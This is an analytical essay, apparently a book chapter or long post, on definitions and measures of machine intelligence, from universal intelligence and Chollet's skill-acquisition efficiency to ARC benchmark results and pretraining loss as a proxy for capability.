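*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if the weights are chosen badly, and that a good exploration method can help. One such method occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. This improves the agent, but its score still depends on the choice of machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that for any single environment, some machine will make an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. For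 example, the right choice of machine would make universal intelligence almost entirely a measure of skill at draughts.

Dominance would avoid the problem because it does not depend on the weights, but Leike's thesis shows that no agent dominates another in the class of all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, one environment rewards only the first agent from then on, and another rewards only the second. Humans therefore cannot surpass a thermostat in every computable environment, and machines cannot surpass humans in every one.

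### Natural machines

The usual reply is that the machines in these proofs are absurd, because a machine with a short code for "punish everything except pressing left" has the punishment built in. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by choosing the one with the fewest internal states. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

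These suggestions exclude the worst cases, but several machines may look equally natural and still give description lengths that differ by a few bits. Two bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B. A few bits matter most for simple environments, which have most of the weight.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tried to remove the choice of machine by averaging over all machines, so that everybody could use the same average. It aimed to give little weight to unnatural machines, on the grounds that they are hard for other machines to imitate. But the paper proves that no such set of weights exists for all machines, though one may exist for some smaller classes.

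Genewein and colleagues suggest counting only tasks "of current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also mention a softer version that just makes such tasks more probable. They use the score to make sense of a continuum of intelligence from present systems to AIXI, rather than using it literally.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems say

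We can't avoid choosing weights by treating all problems equally, because the no-free-lunch theorems mean that every method would then get the same average score. Suppose we see the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and have to guess the third. A program that repeats the second digit is right for four of the eight possible strings (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that guesses the opposite is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four out of eight.

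Now suppose that simple strings are more common, so that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six share the remaining half. The first program is right with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves more generally that some methods are better than others on average if simpler problems, meaning those with lower Kolmogorov complexity, are more likely.

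The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that general intelligence is impossible. They weight all problems equally, which amounts to assuming a world made mostly of noise, since fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than ten bits. We don't seem to live in such a world, but the theorems don't determine which problems should get more weight.

Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify their weights for different environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) is more sympathetic to simplicity, but says that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's assumptions match real-world problems. That seems the right test, and it requires evidence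 about whether those problems are simple in the required sense, which a definition can't provide.

### Turning the formula into a test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating complexity by sampling environments. They generated random programs in a variant of BF, a language with a handful of one-character commands, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so a plain average of an agent's rewards over the sample gives simple environments more weight. They tested a prototype on several learning programs. They also defended using a very simple language, which leaves little room for hidden bias. The results still depend on that language, but anyone can repeat them.

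Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that sampling alone would not be enough, because the simplest environments have too much influence. They estimated that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection with a higher cut-off. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 determine almost the entire score.

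High complexity does not guarantee a difficult task, either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that follows no pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps for ever. Describing it takes a long program, but an agent with a good memory only has to wait for the repetition.

Their alternative is an "anytime" test, which gives a rough result whenever someone stops it and a better one if it runs longer. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a computer can calculate, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps counts as 110. The test uses only environments that keep responding to the agent and in which random behaviour earns nothing on average. It starts with very easy ones, then adjusts their complexity and speed to suit the agent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive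 tests*, explain that the result reflects how far the agent gets in complexity and speed, not its average over every environment.

People had already taken the C-test, an earlier test from the same line of work that asks for the next letter in a series. One of the easiest series was *a, d, g, j*, followed by *m*. A program generated the series and rated their complexity, so the difficulty ratings did not depend on how many people answered correctly. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, which suggested that a simple program could also do well on the C-test. A test that ranks people sensibly can therefore still be a poor way to compare people with machines.

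Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the newer test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that records how well each action has worked in each situation. Each person or program moved around a set of three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards respectively. Nobody told the participants which was which. The test had seven exercises, with 350 moves in total.

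Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn 0 on average. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both did worse when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex, though the correlation was weaker for people.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they mention several advantages it had over the university researchers. For example, they had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, and it could wipe its memory between exercises, which people could not. But they mainly blame the choice of environments, which were mostly very simple and left no room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the prototype does not measure intelligence properly.

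They are probably right, but their conclusion depended little on the formula. When the test's results contradicted what everyone already believed about people and Q-learning, the researchers kept the belief and changed the test. That is reasonable when the answer is obvious, but it would not help with a machine whose intelligence was in dispute.

### Simple goals and complex behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, also uses simplicity, but applies it to agents and their goals. Any behaviour is perfect for some goal, so Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the goal from the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it.

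Suppose an agent does well at a goal that takes 50 bits to describe, and the shortest program that does at least as well is 1,000 bits long. From the program's length, Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal's description and a penalty for the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to different environments before seeing any evidence. If the penalty is 30 bits, the agent scores 1,000 − 50 − 30 = 920. If the goal is "do exactly what this agent does", describing it takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, so the score is about zero at most. The agent's intelligence is its highest score across all goals and priors.

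If we fix the goal and the prior, this measure is essentially optimisation power, with the agent's whole way of behaving as the outcome and a randomly generated program as the baseline. If the shortest program that does as well as the agent is 1,000 bits long, a random program does as well with probability roughly 2^−1,000, so the agent has about 1,000 bits of optimisation power.

Kosoy's measure is less sensitive to the choice of reference machine than Legg and Hutter's, because it uses complexity directly and not as an exponent. Switching reference machines can change a score by at most a fixed number of bits. If that number is 100, the switch will not reverse the order of two agents that score 10,000 and 20,000, but it could reverse the order of two agents that are 50 bits apart.

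Another version takes computing resources into account. It adds the memory a program needs and the logarithm of the time it takes, each multiplied by a weight that someone has to choose. This helps distinguish subtraction from satisfiability, to which optimisation power gave the same 300 bits even though one task was trivial and the other hard. Subtracting two 300-digit binary numbers takes perhaps 1,000 steps, which adds 10 bits if each doubling of the time adds one bit. If the best method for some satisfiability problem needed 2^100 steps, the time would add 100 bits, so an agent that could solve it would get much more credit.

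However, the penalty on the prior seems to have a loophole. It measures how badly the prior neglects the environments that a simplicity-based prior would consider likely. Suppose a prior gives those environments 1/1,000 of its probability and gives the rest to a single world that rewards only one long, random-looking sequence of actions. The penalty is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is, so an agent that mindlessly produced the sequence could score thousands of bits. To prevent this, the measure would also have to penalise the information needed to describe that world. Even then, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the shortest program that does as well as the agent.

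### The Relativity of AGI

Many people skip these measures and ask whether a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this question has no answer until we specify the set of possible tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use, including computing, memory, time, practice and outside tools.

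Majumdar then lists nine requirements for AGI. The basic one is breadth, meaning that the system reaches a required score on a large enough share of the tasks it is likely to meet. It must also adapt within a task, benefit from experience of other tasks, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. Finally, it must be able to pursue high-level goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success, and respect constraints.

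The first theorem is that a system can have AGI under one distribution of tasks and lack it under another. The proof uses two worlds, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. A related theorem is that if a system has to do well on average under every distribution, its guaranteed average is its score on its worst task. If a system scores 0.95 on 99 tasks and 0.02 on one other, its guaranteed average is 0.02.

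These results follow almost directly from the definitions, since a weighted average depends on the weights. They apply to anyone who says that a machine is more general than a person without saying which tasks count. They don't refute Legg and Hutter, who specify a distribution once they have chosen a reference machine. Humans also fail the strictest version of generality. Majumdar notes that people are bad at large-scale arithmetic and good at language partly because of the surroundings they are used to.

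Another theorem concerns fragility. According to the abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate we are willing to accept. Suppose we allow failure on 5 per cent of tasks. If a system currently never fails, shifting less than 5 per cent of the probability cannot push it over the limit. If it already fails on 4.9 per cent, moving a little over 0.1 per cent to a task it cannot do is enough. A system's fragility therefore depends on the gap between its current failure rate and the limit, which we can measure.

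Majumdar also derives a limit on how far a system's average score on the tasks it practised can differ from its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. The limit is √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of practice tasks and *I* is the amount of information about them that the system retains, measured with natural logarithms. With 100 tasks and *I* = 2, the expected difference is at most 0.2. When *I* is small, the practice score is a better guide to new tasks, because a system that remembers little about its practice tasks cannot have done well just by memorising them. This contradicts Majumdar's conclusion that evidence of transfer is unreliable when *I* is small.

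The last main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it has AGI. This resembles the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Majumdar infers that it makes no sense for an AI to improve itself repeatedly while relying on its own certificate that it is still general. But the result only rules out a procedure that is right about every system, and we rarely need one. If a system succeeds on all of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the chosen distribution, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3 per cent of tasks from that distribution, and an AI could run the same check on its successor.

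## Is intelligence what a system can do, or how quickly it learns?

An agent that only looks up its moves in a table can get nearly the highest score for universal intelligence without learning anything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the experience and built-in knowledge it uses. The table-lookup agent would get a very low score under this definition.

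### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet objects that most tests of AI measure skill at a task the developers know in advance, and that developers can "buy" as much of this skill as they like, for example by building in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. We can't draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, because its programmers did most of the learning for it. Chollet considers a finished program of this kind no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

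The other way is practice. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and copy the response from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations it would play well, but they would not help it play a different game. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

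Chollet accepts that none of this matters to someone who just wants a machine that plays chess, but it does matter if we want to know how the machine would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for.

### Skill divided by information

In Chollet's formula, a learner practises a task and then produces a program that has to take the test on its own. The learner's credit for the task is

value of the task × skill reached × difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

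and its intelligence is its average credit over a chosen set of tasks. The last three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Suppose that this program is 1,000 bits long.

Prior knowledge is the share of the program that the learner has from the start. If it starts with 400 of the program's 1,000 bits, its prior knowledge is 0.4. Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives during practice and has not yet absorbed. A learner that absorbs everything the first time needs only the other 600 bits, so its experience is 0.6. A slower learner may need to receive the same information several times, and each time counts until the learner has absorbed it. If the total is 1,600 bits, its experience is 1.6.

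The difficulty of generalisation is the fraction of the test solution still missing after combining the simplest program that performs perfectly on the practice tasks with what the learner knew at the start. If 500 bits of a 1,000-bit solution are missing, the difficulty is 0.5.

Suppose both learners reach the same skill, and that value times skill is 1. The fast learner scores 0.5/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5 and the slow one scores 0.5/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.25. Suppose a third learner's programmer built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. It needs only 100 more, so its denominator is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the same as the fast learner's. But because no more than 100 bits can be missing, its difficulty is at most 0.1, and so is its score. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the score mainly by making the task less difficult for the learner.

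Like Yudkowsky, Chollet divides by what a system uses, but he counts information and leaves out computing time, which he mentions as a possible addition. Oddly, his measure gives a learner no credit if the simplest rule that fits the training data also passes the test, because the difficulty of generalisation is then zero. The simplest rule fails in one of his examples, where a learner has to label points on a line and knows that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". That rule labels only points above zero "true", so it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

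By this reasoning, a physicist shows no intelligence in finding the simplest law that fits the known data if that law then predicts all the new data. Chollet admits that this part of his definition may seem counterintuitive, but replies that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than fitting the past. That is often true, but the simplest law can be extremely hard to find, and the formula does not count finding it as intelligence.

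Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offered it as a guide for research and for building tests, and said other definitions may also be valid. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

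### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with 1,000 different puzzles. Each puzzle usually shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, including choosing its size. Every square must be right, and the test-taker gets three tries.

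ARC is designed to make prior knowledge and experience equal for all test-takers, not to measure them. Its puzzles contain no words or learned symbols and require only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge. This includes the assumptions that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with a basic grasp of number and geometry. Each puzzle gives only a few examples from which to learn its rule, and developers never see the private puzzles. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill and is informative about learning only if these precautions work.

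Chollet reported in 2019 that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles without training. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept the grids but was much harder for machines. The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, reports that one small neural network solved about 45 per cent of the first version and 8 per cent of the second.

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score depends on how many actions a system takes on each level, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A system scores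 100 per cent if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, participants earned $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost $12.78 before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy the brain uses per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, about 19,000 times less. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so a machine that matches the baseline matches a typical successful player, who may be better than a typical person.

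### How the scores rose

Machines have now almost completely solved all three versions. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 per cent on the first version, 95.8 on the second and 100 on the third. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 93 per cent on every version.

A year earlier, the second version still looked difficult. In December 2025, ARC Prize scored the best commercial model at 37.6 per cent, at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. A system that repeatedly refined another model's answers reached 54 per cent, at $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that must run offline with limited computing power. The 2025 winner scored 24.03 per cent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and the next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

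Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best model scored 0.51 per cent at the launch in March 2026, and in July GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when ARC Prize's standard software connected it to the games and 99.9 per cent when a "provider adapter" did, according to figures from ARC Prize and Faisal. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

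| Model | Date (2026) | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the full test cost about $26,000 with the standard software and $19,000 with the adapter. When the model was set to "low" reasoning, the cost with the standard software rose to $38,000 and the score fell to 17.5 per cent.

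ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down.

### What the scores mean

The simplest explanation is that machines have become efficient learners. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

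But developers have also trained for the tests, at least for the grid puzzles. In 2019 Chollet wanted tasks for which nobody could easily generate new examples, but the team that won the 2025 contest made heavy use of artificially generated data. Some researchers have tested how far a system can get without outside data. A program called CompressARC solved 20 to 34 per cent of the first version's puzzles with no earlier training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. The network solved 44 per cent of the first version's public puzzles but 7 per cent of the second's. These systems learn from very little data, but they score far below the leading models, which are much bigger and have trained on much more.

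Much of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came without any change to the models, so training for the test does not easily explain it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that has a model express each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this reached 99 per cent on the public games in July, when the official record on the private ones was 7.78 per cent. The low scores in spring therefore partly reflected how ARC Prize connected the models to the games. However, people who write such software can study the public games, which may have helped.

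The tests may also capture only part of what Chollet meant. ARC Prize says so itself, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical but partly admiring assessment, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) makes a similar point and says the key unknown is how robust the model's abilities are.

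ARC Prize says its tests measure the gap that remains between AI and AGI, so when machines master one version, it builds another. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. On this approach, the gap will close only when nobody can devise a task that people learn more efficiently than machines do. That is a reasonable standard, but no single score can show that a machine has met it.

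### What should count as experience?

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions inside the game. It leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, and most of these models have trained on many terabytes of text. If that training were counted, the machines' advantage might disappear.

Training text counts against a model in Chollet's formula. What the model already knows about the task is prior knowledge if we treat the trained model as the learner, and the text is experience if we treat the training procedure as the learner. Both are in the denominator, but the formula counts only information that helps with the task, so having read a million recipes barely lowers a model's score for solving a maze. The amount of training text is therefore not enough to work out how much it lowers the score. We would have to know how many bits of it help with the maze, and nobody has measured that.

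People also have experience that the test doesn't count. An adult has spent decades looking at objects and finding her way around, and may have played hundreds of video games. She also has whatever evolution built in. One could argue that evolution's billions of years of trial and error count as part of her experience, in which case even a newborn is a very slow learner.

Chollet answers that evolution passes on little information. It can record only things that affected survival and stayed the same for long periods, and humans share most of their Core Knowledge with other primates. The size of the genome supports this, since about three billion letters at two bits each can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. On this view, we should count how much information a newborn inherits, however long evolution took to produce it. This seems right, but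 by the same rule we should judge a trained model by what it retains, not by how much text it was trained on.

It is harder to decide which inherited abilities are knowledge and which are intelligence. Chollet thinks a test should control for knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist, but not for inherited learning strategies, because he regards those as intelligence. He concedes that the boundary is subjective and that our ability to navigate could fall on either side. His formula does not separate the two, since its measure of prior knowledge covers everything in the initial system, including how that system learns.

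The same choice arises for machines. Suppose a model has learned from text how to form a hypothesis and test it. If we count this skill as knowledge, it lowers the model's score, as a good memory for chess openings would, but if we count it as a learning strategy, it is what we wanted to measure. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about whether it learns more efficiently than a person.

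Better accounting would also not fix how Chollet's formula treats a machine that already knows how to do everything people can do. The machine has nothing left to learn, so every task has a difficulty of zero and the formula gives it no intelligence. Yet it would surpass people at any job they tried. Skill-acquisition efficiency helps predict how a system will handle something new, but it is a poor guide to what the system can already do.

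### Adapting with too little

Adaptation is also central to the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, which is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it lacks sufficient knowledge and resources. In his account, such a system has limited computing power, must respond in time to tasks that can arrive at any moment, and must be ready for information of any kind, including evidence against its existing beliefs.

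Under Wang's definition, a calculator is not intelligent because it has all it needs to subtract, and AIXI is not because it needs unlimited computing power. A doctor who has to treat an unfamiliar illness before the test results arrive does qualify, and may act intelligently even if her guess turns out to be wrong. Wang's definition therefore includes time pressure, which Chollet's formula leaves out. Players of ARC-AGI-3 also have to act with incomplete knowledge, but they can think for as long as they want.

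The main weakness of Wang's definition is that it separates intelligent systems from others but provides no number for comparing two intelligent systems. It also depends on what counts as "insufficient". A program that gradually learned to play a simple game perfectly would stop being intelligent at that game once it had nothing left to learn. Wang's supporters could reply, as Chollet would, that the program then has skill rather than intelligence.

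### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further than Chollet and reject human generality as a goal. They argue that people are specialists who are good at what their ancestors needed and hardly notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they conclude that he is good only by human standards, because it is not hard to write a program that plays far better.

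Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, and the disagreement is largely about the word "general". Chollet had already written that human cognition is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

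They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement for the concept of AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They expect the best systems to specialise, because spreading limited resources over many tasks leaves less for each one, and they see no reason why an AI that predicts protein structures should also fold laundry.

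The ARC results give this expectation little support. General-purpose models scored 95.8 per cent on the second version and 100 on the third, while the best entries built for the contests scored 91.25 and 72.56. The comparison is uneven because the contest entries had to run on much less computing power, but broad training clearly did not stop the general models from doing well on a narrow test. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often specialise internally, by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. But if that counts as specialisation, it is hard to see what result would count against their view.

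They admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful. A more serious objection is that prior training can raise a model's learning speed just as it raises its skill. A model that has practised a thousand card games will learn the next one quickly, but its speed alone does not show whether it learns well or had little left to learn. Chollet designed his formula to separate learning ability from prior preparation, which a measure of speed alone combines.

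Learning speed also depends on the unit it is measured in and the target level. Suppose one system reaches amateur level at a new game after 10 rounds and never improves, while another takes 100 rounds to reach that level and 1,000 to beat the world champion. The first is the faster learner only if the target is amateur level. The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence sets the target by requiring systems to exceed people. But Goldfeder and colleagues also want researchers to stop anchoring their tests to human performance, and researchers can't tell whether a system exceeds people without measuring how well people do.

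## Does better prediction of text measure intelligence?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they are trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Developers measure how well a model predicts with a single number, the pretraining loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies compare their models by this number and agree on limits to it. Unlike the ARC tests, this measure does not require anyone to invent puzzles.

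### From probabilities to loss

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. We calculate the loss by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

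Suppose a text begins "The dog" and continues "chased the cat", and a model gives "chased" a probability of 1/8, "the" 1/2 and "cat" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Researchers also call the loss the log-perplexity, because raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, which is 4 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

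With base-two logarithms, the first model's losses are 3, 1 and 2 bits, a total of 6. An efficient code uses shorter strings for likelier tokens, so a computer that has the model could store the three words in roughly 6 bits. With the better model, it would need only 3. Conversely, a code that uses 3 bits for a token in effect gives it a probability of 1/8. Predicting text and compressing it are therefore the same task. Wentworth used the same link between probability and code length when he turned utility into the length of a description.

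Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) explains how prediction can compress text. A person guesses a text letter by letter, and we record only how many guesses each letter took. An identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn that list of numbers back into the text. A better guesser gets more letters right on the first try, so the list contains more ones and takes less space to store.

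Compression contests usually count the size of the program that unpacks the file. The prize Hutter launched in 2006 for compressing part of Wikipedia does this. Pretraining loss doesn't count the size of the model, so a huge model could get a loss near zero on any text it had memorised. Developers therefore measure the loss on "held-out" text, which they keep out of the training data.

### Intelligence as compression

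Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques developers use to build AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, the best way to follow AI progress is to track how good the compressors are.

Grammar alone is enough to predict many tokens, but predicting others can require intelligence. If a programmer comments that the next line fixes a bug, for example, a model can predict that line well only if it can find the bug. Once a model predicts the easy tokens well, it can keep improving only by getting better at the harder ones.

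OpenAI tested base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training, on a fixed, held-out set of its own code. The table gives some of the results, including figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
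| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be, and thinks that developers may not be testing for them yet. (A loss of 0.693 is exactly one bit per token, the uncertainty of a coin toss, but nobody has given a reason to think that this matters.)

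Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is a serious limitation. Researchers have known since 2020 that loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, so they can often forecast a model's loss before training it. But a forecast that loss will reach 0.70 is little help in judging whether the model could run a company.

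A model's average loss does not show which predictions improved. Suppose that one token in a file of 1,000 depends on finding the bug. If a model raises its probability for that token from 1/1,000 to 1/2, its average loss on the file falls by 0.006. If it still can't find the bug but raises its probability for 500 routine tokens from 0.90 to 0.92, its average loss falls by 0.011, nearly twice as much.

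Equal reductions in loss therefore need not be equal gains in ability. An online essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but does not change in proportion to it. Loss also has no usable zero, because even a perfect predictor could not always tell what a programmer would type next. There is a floor that no model can get below, and nobody knows where it is. On OpenAI's code, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 removed 59 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 33 per cent if it is 0.3.

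### Seven times faster

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they came out. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the calculation. If the loss kept falling at the faster rate from that model's 0.732, it would enter Pachocki's range within three months and fall below it within about four. At the slower rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach the range.

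The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and could make quick progress with computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, combined two years of research. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this explanation as the default.

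The figures are consistent with this. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The slow period therefore looks more like an early drop followed by a long standstill. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, roughly a quarter of the recent rate. If some of the recent fall comes from OpenAI catching up, it should slow once OpenAI has done so.

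The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for its best internal model that November. By this rough comparison, loss fell about 2.4 times as fast in the later period. This is a clear acceleration at a company that had no such standstill to make up for, but it is much smaller than OpenAI's.

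### Tokens of different sizes

Some of the change in OpenAI's figures may come from how it measured them. Models divide text into tokens differently, and O'Shei (2026) warns in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that this changes the loss even if two models are equally capable. Suppose two models each compress the same sentence to 6 bits, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into six. The first has a loss of 2 bits per token, and the second has a loss of 1.

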